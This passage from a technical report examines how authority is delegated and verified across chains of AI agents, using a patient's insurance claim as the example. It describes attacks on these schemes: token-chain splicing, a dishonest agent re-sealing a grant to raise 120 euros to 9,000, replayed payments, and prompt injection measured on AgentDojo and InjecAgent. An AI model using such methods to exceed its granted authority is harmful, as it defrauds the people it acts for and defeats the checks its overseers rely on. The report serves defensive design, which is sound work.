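| Conditional | Authority that applies while a condition holds | The insurer's agent can pay only if the hospital has confirmed the treatment |
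| Depth-bounded | Authority it can pass on at most K times | With K = 1, the hospital's agent can pass the claim to the insurer's agent, which cannot pass it on |
| Temporal | Authority for a set period | The hospital's agent must file the claim by noon on Friday |
| Group | Authority that needs several people's approval | Both parents must approve a claim for their child |

A sender can combine most of these types of delegation. In the table of grants for the reimbursement, for example, every grant has a scope, an expiry and a depth limit. Temporal delegation is a special case of conditional delegation. Full delegation, which Ibrahim and Li liken to impersonation, is the one to avoid. It passes the narrowing check because every set of permissions is a subset of itself. Agents can therefore pass the check at every handoff and still give the last receiver far more authority than it needs.

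Scoped delegation limits the damage when a subagent reads something malicious. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, a planning agent lets one subagent read a project's documents and another change its code. If a document contains an instruction to publish the code, the reading subagent may treat it as genuine but has no permission to act on it. The planner could still accept the instruction and pass it to the coding subagent, whose scope would allow it.

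In tests with simulated data, Ibrahim and Li's software typically took less than 7 milliseconds to check a permission, so delay is not a strong argument against these checks. Ibrahim and Li only outline the additions needed for depth limits and group approval.

### Can the sender predict what a subtask will need?

A sender has to set these limits before the work starts, when it may not know what the work involves. If the grant is too narrow, the receiver stalls, but a grant broad enough to prevent that gives a malicious instruction more permissions to exploit. Zhang and Zhang add that the permissions an agent needs can change even when the agent does not. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a change to publishing it now needs permission to alter a remote system.

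Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give an example from the code-hosting service GitHub. An agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every project the user can access. A token that only allowed reading that one project would be much safer, but the agent could not use it for the user's next task, fixing a bug.

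*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well models predict the permissions a task needs, using 100 tasks from an invented company. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. For an even smaller model trained for the purpose, the rates were 21% and 23%. Making the models more or less cautious mostly reduced one error by increasing the other. Neither model met the standard Noyan set in advance, which included withholding a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks.

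Rough predictions still removed much of the risk. Compared with granting every permission, limits based on an employee's department cut the risk-weighted total by 28%, and adding predictions for each task raised the reduction to 84%. These figures overstate the benefit because they also count permissions that the system wrongly withheld.

Training can also reduce the conflict between safety and completing tasks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task needed. In the training run they selected, excess-authority errors on new tasks fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed 98% of runs safely, up from 64%.

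The objection is therefore a good argument against grants that nobody can adjust, but a weaker one against starting with a narrow grant. How much harm a missing permission does depends on how quickly the agent can get it and whether anyone reviews the request properly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals to make the prompts stop.

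Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little authority and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Holding extra authority would use up a budget, which would give the agent a reason to choose less powerful tools and return permissions early. The agent could never combine certain permissions in the same session, such as reading untrusted text, reading private data and publishing externally. In a simulated example, an agent fixing a bug held write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. The simulation only illustrates the idea, and nobody yet knows whether real agents would respond to such a budget.

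### Asking for more authority partway through

The Model Context Protocol has a procedure for requesting more permissions during a task. If an agent's token does not cover an action, the server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error and lists the permissions the action needs. The agent's software then requests a new token and tries again, but no more than a few times. The new request should include the agent's earlier permissions so that it does not lose access it still needs. An agent's authority can therefore grow over a long task. When it later hands off part of the work, it should issue a new, narrow grant instead of forwarding all the permissions it has collected.

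A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs further credentials. In version 1.0, a request for authorisation can travel back along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the hospital's agent asked about the 135-euro invoice and received a yes, it would have no standard way to tell whether that yes covered one claim or every claim that week.

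*ToolFence* (2026), a proposed permission system, turns a refused action into a pending proposal that includes the action's exact details. A trusted program or a separate model reviews the proposal, and any approval covers only that action with those details. The agent must then submit the action again. Zhang and Zhang would also set a limit on authority that only a new grant from the user can raise. A good record could earn an agent more authority within that limit but could not raise the limit, because the agent may have produced the record itself.

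In the reimbursement example, the hospital's agent should send the 135-euro invoice with its request and ask for permission to file that one claim. If the patient agrees, the patient's agent should revoke the old grant before it issues the new one. If both grants stay valid, the hospital's agent has permission to file two claims worth up to 255 euros in total.

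## How is a chain of delegated authority recorded?

The limits a sender sets are useful only if later agents can read them and tell whether anyone has changed them. The insurer's agent, for example, needs a record that the patient allowed a claim of up to 120 euros and that the hospital's agent received its permission from the patient's agent. The two main ways to extend such a record at each handoff are for an authorisation server to issue a new token, or for the agent that holds a token to add restrictions to it and pass it on without contacting the server.

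The samples below show the record the hospital's agent attaches when it files the claim. They use readable names and times in place of the long identifiers and signatures in real tokens.

### Nested names

OAuth is the most common standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. RFC 8693, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* standard from 2020, added a way to name the agents in a delegation chain. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes many of the internet's technical standards.) A token for the reimbursement might contain:

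```
{
  "iss": "authorisation-server",
  "aud": "insurer",
  "exp": "Friday 12:00",
  "scope": "file-claim",
  "sub": "patient",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hospital-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "patient-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies the patient, whose rights are being used. The outer "act", short for actor, identifies the hospital's agent, which is acting now. The "act" inside it identifies the patient's agent, which acted earlier. The first four fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the scope.

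To get this token, the hospital's agent asks the server to exchange the one it received from the patient's agent for one that the insurer will accept. The server makes the hospital's agent the current actor, moves the patient's agent one level down and signs the new token.

Under the standard, the insurer's software must decide access using only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the insurer can refuse a claim because it does not accept the hospital's agent, but not because of which agent came before it.

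This leaves most of the chain unverified. Only the server signs the token, so there is no independent evidence that the patient's agent handed over the task. The entries under "act" identify the agents but don't record what each was allowed to do, and an expiry time, for example, has no meaning there. An auditor can see the final scope but cannot check that every handoff narrowed it.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, describes how an attacker could exploit this. Someone who takes over the hospital's agent could send the server two genuine tokens, one carrying the patient's authority and the other identifying a pharmacy's agent that has only worked for other patients. RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same task, so the server may issue a correctly signed token that records the pharmacy's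 agent as acting for this patient.

The write-up derives the attack from the text of the standard and does not demonstrate it on a real system. The result would also look much like an ordinary handoff if the hospital's agent had permission to delegate further. A token can exclude the pharmacy's agent by including a "may_act" field, which names who may become the next actor. But the field is optional, and it does not help if the attacker controls the agent it names.

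The write-up's stronger point is that people rarely treat names in a log as merely informational. If the patient disputes a claim, an investigator will use the nested names to decide which agent was at fault, whatever their intended purpose in the standard. Two other proposals from 2026 are meant to make those names more dependable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use "act" across several token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats, which range from disclosing the whole path to disclosing only the current actor.

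### A signed record for each handoff

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, keep "act" for the current actor and add a list called "delegation_chain" for the history:

```
{
  "sub": "patient",
  "act": { "sub": "hospital-agent" },
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "patient-agent",
      "delegatee_id": "hospital-agent",
      "delegation_timestamp": "Wednesday 10:15",
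      "scope": "confirm-treatment file-claim settle-claim",
      "delegated_policy": "one claim, Tuesday, max 120 euros",
      "operation_summary": "Claim for physiotherapy",
      "root_evidence_ref": "consent-4471",
      "delegator_signature": "(by patient-agent)",
      "as_signature": "(by authorisation-server)"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each record covers one handoff between agents. It must name both agents and include the time and the server's signature. The scope, the more detailed policy and the summary are optional. If the hospital's agent later delegates to the insurer's agent, the server puts a second record in front of this one.

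The patient's original grant to their agent is not in the list. Instead, "root_evidence_ref" points to evidence of it, which might include the text on the consent screen and the time the patient clicked the button.

The server's signature attests that it checked the handoff before it issued the token. It must confirm that:

- the sending agent's own token is valid and allows delegation;
- the requested scope is no wider than the sending agent's;
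- the receiving agent is genuine and active;
- the user has approved the handoff, if the server decided that approval was necessary.

The draft recommends asking the user about agents new to them, high-risk operations such as financial transactions, and handoffs to another organisation. The reimbursement could meet all three conditions, so the patient would probably be asked to approve the hospital's agent.

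The sending agent can sign the same fields with its own private key. When a record carries both the server's signature and the sending agent's, neither of them can forge it alone, though they could still forge it together. A dishonest hospital's agent cannot invent a grant from the patient's agent because it has neither the server's key nor the patient's agent's key. A compromised server cannot produce the patient's agent's signature, and the patient's agent cannot later deny having made the handoff.

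This protection is limited because the draft recommends the agent's signature but does not require it. A compromised server could leave the signature out, and the insurer would notice only if it rejected records without one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that systems that accept such records rely solely on trust in the server.

The detailed policy raises a similar problem. Some policy languages are so expressive that no program can always determine whether one policy is narrower than another. In those cases, the draft lets the receiver rely on the server's signature instead of comparing the policies itself.

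Even a fully signed chain can depart from what the user meant. In the draft's example, the user approves a screen with the words "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". Two handoffs later, another agent checks a shop's stock. The token includes a note that someone interpreted "manage cart" to cover inventory operations, but the signatures do not show whether the user would agree.

The format covers only linear chains, in which each agent receives its authority from one other agent. In each record after the oldest, the delegating agent must be the one that received the task in the record before. If the insurer's agent needs authority from both the hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent to settle a combined claim, two paths from the patient meet at the insurer's agent, and a single ordered list cannot represent both. Liu and colleagues leave such cases to future extensions. An agent can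 still delegate to several others, but each gets a separate chain that does not mention the rest, so a total budget across them still needs its own check.

Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so a chain of five handoffs, the draft's suggested maximum, takes up 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Many web systems accept only about 8 kilobytes of header data with a request. A server can instead store the chain and put a link to it in the token, but the receiver then has to fetch the chain.

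The proposal is at an early stage. Liu and colleagues posted the first version on 7 June 2026 as an individual submission. By July there was no second version, and no IETF working group had adopted the proposal. The first version expires on 8 December 2026.

### Macaroons

Both OAuth formats require a server at every handoff. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, whose authority the holder can narrow without contacting a server. The name is a play on the "cookies" that websites use to keep people logged in.

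Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret key with some text and produces a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or work backwards from the value to the key. Writing H(key, text) for this function, the reimbursement would work like this:

1. The patient logs in to the insurer. The insurer picks a secret root key, K, and a random identifier. It computes S0 = H(K, identifier) and gives the identifier and S0 to the patient's agent.
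2. The patient's agent adds a restriction, called a caveat: "Tuesday, max 120 euros". It uses S0 as the key to compute S1 = H(S0, "Tuesday, max 120 euros"). It sends the hospital's agent the identifier, the caveat and S1, but keeps S0 to itself.
3. The hospital's agent adds the caveat "max 95 euros", computes S2 = H(S1, "max 95 euros") and attaches the new macaroon to the claim.
4. The insurer uses the identifier to find K, repeats the calculations and checks that it also gets S2. It then checks that the claim satisfies every caveat.

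The macaroon that reaches the insurer is short:

```
identifier:  7f3a91
caveat:      Tuesday, max 120 euros
caveat:      max 95 euros
signature:   S2
```

The hospital's agent cannot remove the 120-euro limit because it would need S0, and it cannot work back to S0 from S1. It could add a "max 150 euros" caveat, but this would not raise the limit because the claim must satisfy all the caveats. The method therefore enforces narrowing without a server.

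A caveat can also require fresh proof from another party. For example, the patient's agent could add a caveat that the hospital's records system must confirm the appointment. The proof is a second macaroon, which the records system might make valid for only a few minutes. The agent that makes the request ties this proof to the main macaroon so that nobody can reuse it for another request. The insurer can check the proof without a prior arrangement with the records system, because the caveat includes an encrypted copy of the key the insurer needs.

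The main weakness, common to schemes that use a shared secret key, is that anyone able to check the macaroon could also forge it. The insurer therefore has to keep K to itself, so the hospital's agent cannot tell whether the permission it received is genuine. It may discover a forgery only when the insurer refuses the claim.

The insurer's ability to forge a macaroon matters more for disputes than for access control. The insurer already controls its own claims system, so it gains little by forging permission to use it. But if the patient denies having authorised a claim, the macaroon does not prove otherwise, because the insurer could have produced it. The macaroon also does not show which agent added which caveat, or whether an agent passed it on unchanged.

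Birgisson and colleagues accepted these weaknesses largely for speed. On their test computer, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, a public-key signature took 458, and creating a new key pair took 54,000.

### Replacing the shared secret with public keys

Biscuit also lets holders add restrictions to a token, but it uses public-key signatures, so an agent can check a token without being able to forge one. Clever Cloud, a hosting company, spent two years developing it to manage access to its own systems, according to the company's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). Biscuit is now an Eclipse Foundation project with versions in several programming languages.

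A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer creates a key pair and signs the first block, which grants the rights, together with the new public key. It gives the private key to the first holder. To narrow the token's rights, that holder writes a second block, creates another key pair and uses the private key it received to sign the block and the new public key. It then passes on the new private key but not the old one. Each holder can therefore add a block but cannot replace an earlier one.

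For the reimbursement, the blocks might contain these rules:

```
block 0 (issuer):
  right("patient-4471", "file-claim");
block 1 (patient's agent):
  check if appointment("tuesday-physio");
  check if amount($a), $a <= 120;
block 2 (hospital's agent):
  check if amount($a), $a <= 95;
```

The software that checks the token fills in the appointment and amount from the claim and tests every rule. The Biscuit specification allows any system with the issuer's public key to do this, so the hospital's agent could check the permission before filing the claim.

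The bracketed labels are for readers and are not part of the token. The new key pairs show that each block follows from the one before it, but they do not identify the agents that used them. Biscuit is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies it and its current private key can use it. Each token has a unique identifier for revocation, but developers are responsible for keeping a list of revoked tokens, according to the project's README on RustRepo.

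OAuth may also come to support offline narrowing. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a server issue one token tied to the first agent's key. That agent could then sign a narrower token tied to the next agent's key, without contacting the server again. Unlike a bearer token, the new token would be useless to a thief without the receiving agent's key.

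### Two designs for AI agents

The Agent Identity Protocol builds on Biscuit and adds the names that a plain Biscuit token lacks. For tasks with several handoffs, *AIP* defines three types of block:

```
authority:   from patient; budget 120; max_depth 2;
             expires Friday 18:00
delegation:  patient-agent to hospital-agent;
             scope file-claim;
             context "Tuesday's physiotherapy"
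completion:  hospital-agent; result hash 9c1e...;
             status "claim filed"
```

The authority block sets the outer limits. In each delegation block, the sending agent must state the purpose of the handoff and the narrower scope, and it signs the block with its own key. An optional completion block contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the result. An auditor can use the hash to detect later changes to the result, but not to confirm that the result was correct.

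A long-lived agent gets an identity linked to its operator's web domain. A temporary subagent can use its public key as its name. This avoids registration, but an auditor can learn little from the key unless the orchestrator recorded which subagent held it.

In tests by the protocol's author, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks. These covered six types of attack, including attempts to exceed the permitted number of handoffs, so the result shows that the software enforces its own rules but not how it would handle new attacks. The paper also understates what OAuth can do. It says that exchanging a token leaves no record of the original chain, but RFC 8693 can preserve the names of earlier actors, without separate signatures.

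Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a simpler record called Human Delegation Provenance. A shortened sample looks like this:

```
session:     claim-session-82
principal:   patient
scope:       intent "Claim for Tuesday's physio, max 120 euros";
             max_hops 3
hop 1:       patient-agent, "ask hospital to file claim"
hop 2:       hospital-agent, "file claim for 95 euros"
signatures:  one for the grant, one for each hop
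```

HDP records what the patient authorised but does not enforce it. If the hospital's agent files a claim for 150 euros, every signature can still be valid, so other software has to compare the amount with the patient's stated intent. A tricked agent could also add a genuine entry with a misleading summary, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot detect this.

Each hop's signature covers the original grant and all earlier hops, so changing one entry invalidates the signatures from that entry onwards. To check the record, an agent needs only the issuer's public key, the current session's identifier and the time.

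Adding to the record is harder because version 0.1 requires every hop to be signed with the issuer's private key, not the agent's. Either the issuer must be reachable to sign each hop, or the agents must share its key, which would let any of them forge the chain. A hop's signature therefore shows that someone with the issuer's key recorded the handoff, not that the named agent made it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in version 0.2.

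### Central issuing or offline narrowing?

| Design | Who must be online for a handoff | Who could forge a handoff | How a grant can end | Growth per handoff | What an auditor can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Authorisation server | The server | Expiry, or revocation at the server | One more name | The agents' names and the final scope |
| Chain delegation draft | Authorisation server | The server and sending agent together, or the server alone if agents do not sign | Expiry, or revocation of one handoff or the whole chain | 500–1,000 bytes | Names, times and any limits recorded |
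| Macaroons | Nobody else | Anyone with the root key | Expiry, deletion of the root key, or lack of a fresh proof | The text of the caveat | The restrictions, but not who added them |
| Biscuit | Nobody else | Anyone with the issuer's private key | Expiry, or a separate revocation list | The new rules, a key and a signature | The restrictions, usually without names |
| AIP | Nobody else | Anyone with the sending agent's key and its token | Expiry | 340–380 bytes | Names, limits, purposes and reported results |
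| HDP 0.1 | Whoever has the issuer's private key | Anyone with that key | Expiry (24 hours by default) or the end of the session | About 400–800 bytes | The patient's stated intent, and each agent's name and summary |

A central server can refuse a handoff, refer it to the patient and keep a list of the agents that hold the patient's authority. If the patient withdraws permission, the server can revoke the whole chain, but the revocation takes effect at once only if the insurer checks each token with the server before accepting it. Otherwise the old token works until it expires, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes.

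The server also learns about every handoff, and no agent can delegate while the server is down. The chain can reveal private information to the receivers, such as which agents the patient uses. Leaving names out protects the patient but makes the record harder to check. In HDP, for example, removing the patient's identity invalidates the signature on the original grant.

With offline narrowing, an agent can delegate even when it can't reach the issuer, but the issuer may never learn of the delegation. If the hospital's agent gives copies of a token to five other agents, the patient has no list of them. To stop them, the patient would have to cancel the original grant, and the insurer would have to learn of the cancellation before it paid.

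Speed is no longer a good reason to choose between central issuing and offline narrowing. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AIP* added 2.35 milliseconds, or less than 0.1% of the total time. A request to a central server takes longer, but a few hundred extra milliseconds hardly matter for a medical claim. Central issuing, with signatures from both the server and the sending agent, suits the reimbursement better because the patient may need to cancel or dispute it later. Offline narrowing makes more sense for an orchestrator that starts dozens of subagents inside one company, gives each a few minutes of read-only access and keeps its own log of them.

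## What must the receiving agent verify before it acts?

When the hospital's agent files the 95-euro claim, the insurer's agent receives a request and a chain of grants, and it has to check both before it pays. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, and Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, each set out such checks in a draft internet standard. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, describe similar ones for agents that pass work along with no orchestrator in charge. Combined, they give the insurer's agent this procedure:

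1. **Authenticate the direct caller.** The signature on the request must match the public key of the hospital's agent.
2. **Check that the message is intact and addressed here.** The signature must cover the whole claim, and the claim must name this insurer's agent as its recipient.
3. **Verify every grant back to the principal.** Each grant needs a valid signature and a link to the one before it. The agent that received one grant must have issued the next, and the first must come from the patient.
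4. **Test narrowing at each step.** No grant may allow more than the grant before it.
5. **Match the action to the last grant.** The claim must be for Tuesday's physiotherapy and for no more than 95 euros.
6. **Check the time.** The request and every grant must still be in force.
7. **Check revocation.** Nobody may have withdrawn any grant in the chain.
8. **Check for replay.** The request must be new and the grant must have a use left. The receiver then records both as used.
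9. **Refuse if any check fails,** or if the receiver cannot complete it. The insurer's agent must not pay the claim or pass it on.

The replay check comes last because it changes the receiver's records. If the insurer's agent marked a grant as used before finishing the other checks, anyone who sent a faulty request with a copy of the grant could use it up and block the real claim. Donno and colleagues follow the same order in their prototype.

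In step 4, a missing limit counts as a violation. If one grant has a maximum of 120 euros and the next has no maximum, the second counts as unlimited under Asor's rules, so the chain fails. The receiver must also refuse if it does not recognise a type of limit.

The two drafts differ on how to compare permissions. Under Asor's rules, a grant for "claims.*" covers "claims.file". Hassan requires the names to match exactly, because two receivers with different matching rules could reach opposite decisions about the same chain. The hospital and the insurer therefore need to agree on the matching rule as well as on the names.

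Under Hassan's rule, one violation anywhere invalidates the whole chain, so a receiver can't salvage a bad chain by accepting only what all its grants have in common. This is safer because an agent that widened one limit may have made other changes that are harder to spot.

The patient's end of the chain is the hardest to verify, because the insurer usually sees only tokens derived from the patient's approval. In the draft by Liu and colleagues, the receiver can ask the authorisation server whether the original grant is still valid, or rely on the server's signature. If neither gives it enough confidence, it should refuse. A chain also fails if any agent in it has lost its identity credentials, even if every signature is valid.

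The general approach is to preserve the delegation chain and narrow the authority at each step. Surapani and colleagues describe this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### Matching the caller to the authority

Suppose the patient also attends a private clinic and has authorised the clinic's agent to claim for a scan. The hospital's agent obtains a copy of that grant and attaches it to its own request. A receiver that checked the caller and the authority separately would accept both, because the hospital's agent did send the request and the patient did issue the grant, though to the clinic.

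The receiving agent must compare the request with the protected record of the delegation. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, where the receiver is an insurer's agent, the agent that signed the request must be the one named as the current caller. The request and the delegation path must both end at the insurer's agent, and the grant attached to the request must match the one in the protected record. If the receiver is an ordinary service with no grant of its own, such as a claims database, Liu and colleagues require the caller to be the agent that received the latest grant.

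Asor uses keys to tie the caller to the authority. Each token contains a fingerprint of its holder's public key, and the caller must prove that it has the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Dalugoda adds a check that the record belongs to the current session, so an agent cannot reuse one from an earlier session.

Authority can also be lost by accident. Surapani and colleagues describe a subagent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software but not the user. The tool can authenticate the calling program, but it cannot connect the call to anyone's permission.

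### Fifteen attacks on the reimbursement

Donno and colleagues tested many of these checks on the reimbursement workflow. Their version has the three agents and a client program that starts the request. They built four configurations, each adding a layer of protection to the one before.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; the plain A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
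| C1 | A signed statement from the direct caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | A sealed record of the patient's authority and the delegation path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The record in C2 contains a hash of the grant, the path, a validity period and a number that the receiver accepts only once. A shared secret key seals it. In C3, each agent signs its requests with its own private key, and the signature covers the text, the sender, the receiver and the attached records.

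The researchers then tried 15 attacks, and the checks rejected 14.

| Type of attack | What the attacker did | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Impersonated another agent | 1 of 1 |
| Request | Changed the text, the caller's statement or the attached record | 3 of 3 |
| Authorisation | Changed the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | 5 of 5 |
| Delegation | Added an unauthorised agent, replaced the destination or widened the scope | 2 of 3 |
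| Freshness | Replayed a request, replayed the authorisation record or used an expired one | 3 of 3 |

The attack that succeeded changed the record of what the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve reimbursements. The code checked that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer, but it skipped step 4, comparing the permissions in one grant with those in the next. Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path-checking code alone. An outsider could not have carried out this attack on the complete system, because changing the record would have broken its seal.

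The researchers also ran 100 honest requests through each configuration and repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The software accepted all 400 honest requests and rejected all 500 attack attempts. These results show that the code responds consistently to the same inputs, but they don't measure its detection rate for attacks in general, because real attackers would try attacks the researchers had not prepared.

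The set-up was simpler than a real claim in several ways. All four participants knew the delegation path in advance, so no agent had to find or choose another. The researchers installed the public keys beforehand and did not test replacing or revoking them. None of the 15 attacks used a revoked grant. The 5.11 milliseconds covers processing on one computer and excludes network time. One run in twenty took more than about 13 milliseconds.

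### From 120 euros to 9,000

In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues made the hospital's agent dishonest. It had its own signing key, as before, and also the shared key that seals the authorisation record. It then did the following:

1. It changed the patient's maximum from 120 euros to 9,000 and recalculated the hash of the grant.
2. It added its usual entry to the delegation path and used the shared key to make a new seal for the whole record.
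3. It wrote a new request to the insurer's agent and signed it with its own private key.

The request passed every check, including those in the insurer's own claims software, because any holder of a shared key can make a valid seal.

The missing narrowing test would not have prevented this, because the hospital's agent had replaced the patient's limit instead of exceeding it. The insurer's agent would have compared a 9,000-euro claim with a 9,000-euro grant.

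The remedy is for the patient's agent to sign the 120-euro grant with its own private key, so that the hospital's agent can check the signature but cannot forge it. The hospital's agent would forward that grant unchanged, along with its own signed and narrower grant. If the hospital's agent changed 120 to 9,000, the patient's agent's signature would fail verification. Donno and colleagues suggest three designs: keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own handoff, or using tokens that intermediaries can only narrow. They did not test any of these designs on this workflow.

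The receiving agent must check both the signature and the narrowing, because an intermediary could otherwise rewrite the limit or sign a grant for more than it received. Even with both checks, the insurer learns only what the patient's agent wrote. If that agent is faulty or compromised, it could still write 9,000 euros and sign it. Laws and colleagues instead start the chain with the user, who signs the original task, the list of agents allowed to work on it and the deadline.

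### One approval, two payments

Replay protection has to cover the request and the grant separately. The hospital's agent creates a new request with a new one-time number each time it contacts the insurer, so it could put last week's grant in a request that the insurer's agent has never seen. The prototype by Donno and colleagues detects this reuse by giving the grant its own one-time number. Hassan warns developers not to confuse the number that protects a message with the one that protects evidence inside it.

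The receiver has to look up a request's number and mark it as used in one step, as with a shared budget counter, in case two copies of the request arrive together. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) does this with a registry that deletes numbers after a set period. Laws and colleagues delete each number once the task's deadline has passed, because the deadline check will reject any later copy. Donno and colleagues kept the numbers in each program's memory, so a restart would erase them. They did not test simultaneous requests or several copies of the insurer's agent.

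An honest agent can bypass all of these checks by accident. Suppose the insurer pays 95 euros but its confirmation gets lost. The hospital's agent can't tell whether the claim succeeded, so it gets a new token and files again. Because every one-time number in the second claim is new, the claim passes the checks and the insurer pays twice.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay and measures how often agents cause it. The study gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcome uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. Ordinary single-use tokens blocked reuse of the old token but allowed all 4,036 repeats, because each repeat came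 with a new token.

Their solution, CapLease, counts the uses of the patient's approval instead of the uses of a token. It keeps a permanent record of the exact action, the patient's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. For a single payment, the record goes through three stages:

1. **Issued.** The patient has confirmed the action. If an agent asks for authorisation again, it gets the same record back.
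2. **Prepared.** Just before paying, the insurer's software reserves the payment under a fixed reference number. Only one request can do this.
3. **Committed.** The payment system has returned a receipt with that number.

If the software crashes between the last two stages, it retries with the same reference number, and the payment system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the payment system doesn't recognise repeated reference numbers, CapLease can still limit how many payments the insurer's software admits, but a retry after a crash could pay twice.

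CapLease blocked all 4,036 repeats. In 12,000 further tests that killed and restarted the software at different points, it duplicated no payments or other effects when the outside system recognised the reference number. An ordinary server with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not from a new type of token. The whole process averaged 0.92 milliseconds.

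The hardest part is recognising when two differently worded requests are for the same action. In a test, CapLease missed 13.9% of equivalent pairs without rules written for each tool, and 0.9% with them. Recognising duplicates is easier for medical claims than for most tasks. If the policy allows only one claim per appointment, the insurer can refuse a second claim for Tuesday's physiotherapy, whatever token comes with it.

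### Checking revocation at every link

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that checks authority each time an agent tries to use a tool. A policy engine issues a short-lived token for the proposed call, and a gateway verifies it just before the call reaches the tool. One agent can delegate its token to another in the same session. The gateway then works backwards from the acting agent's token, the "leaf", to the one the policy engine issued, the "root":

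1. It verifies the signature of the agent that delegated the token.
2. It compares the token's limits with a copy of the previous token's limits, saved when the delegation took place.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks for the previous token until it reaches the root, which must carry the policy engine's signature.

The gateway never reuses the result of an earlier check. If the patient cancels the claim on Thursday morning, the grant to the hospital's agent still has a valid signature and has not expired, so the gateway has to look further back than that grant to find the cancellation. If it reused a successful check from Wednesday, it would pay the cancelled claim.

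When an agent delegates a token under AGENTCAP, it can reduce only the token's lifetime, number of calls and remaining handoffs. The action and resource must stay the same, so an agent with a token to manage claims could not turn it into one for filing a single claim.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). They used GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, neither of which is current.

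| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it completed 74.9% of the attacked tasks, compared with 59.6% for Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes its own rules for each task. The two systems stopped about the same number of attacks.

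Some of the attacks that still worked only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others exploited gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive field that nobody had marked as sensitive. Each percentage comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

These results are mostly about single agents that read malicious text, so they show little about delegation chains, for which there is much less evidence. In controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or to use it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work, so they have not tested a chain from a patient to a hospital to an insurer.

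AGENTCAP gives the agent a reason when it refuses a call, so that the agent can look for an authorised alternative. In Xu and colleagues' test of 100 attacked tasks, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan. Since an attacker could also use the reasons to look for gaps, AGENTCAP lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. By default, the agent can no longer make changes after two refusals in a row, and loses all access after a third.

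### Every agent, or only the last?

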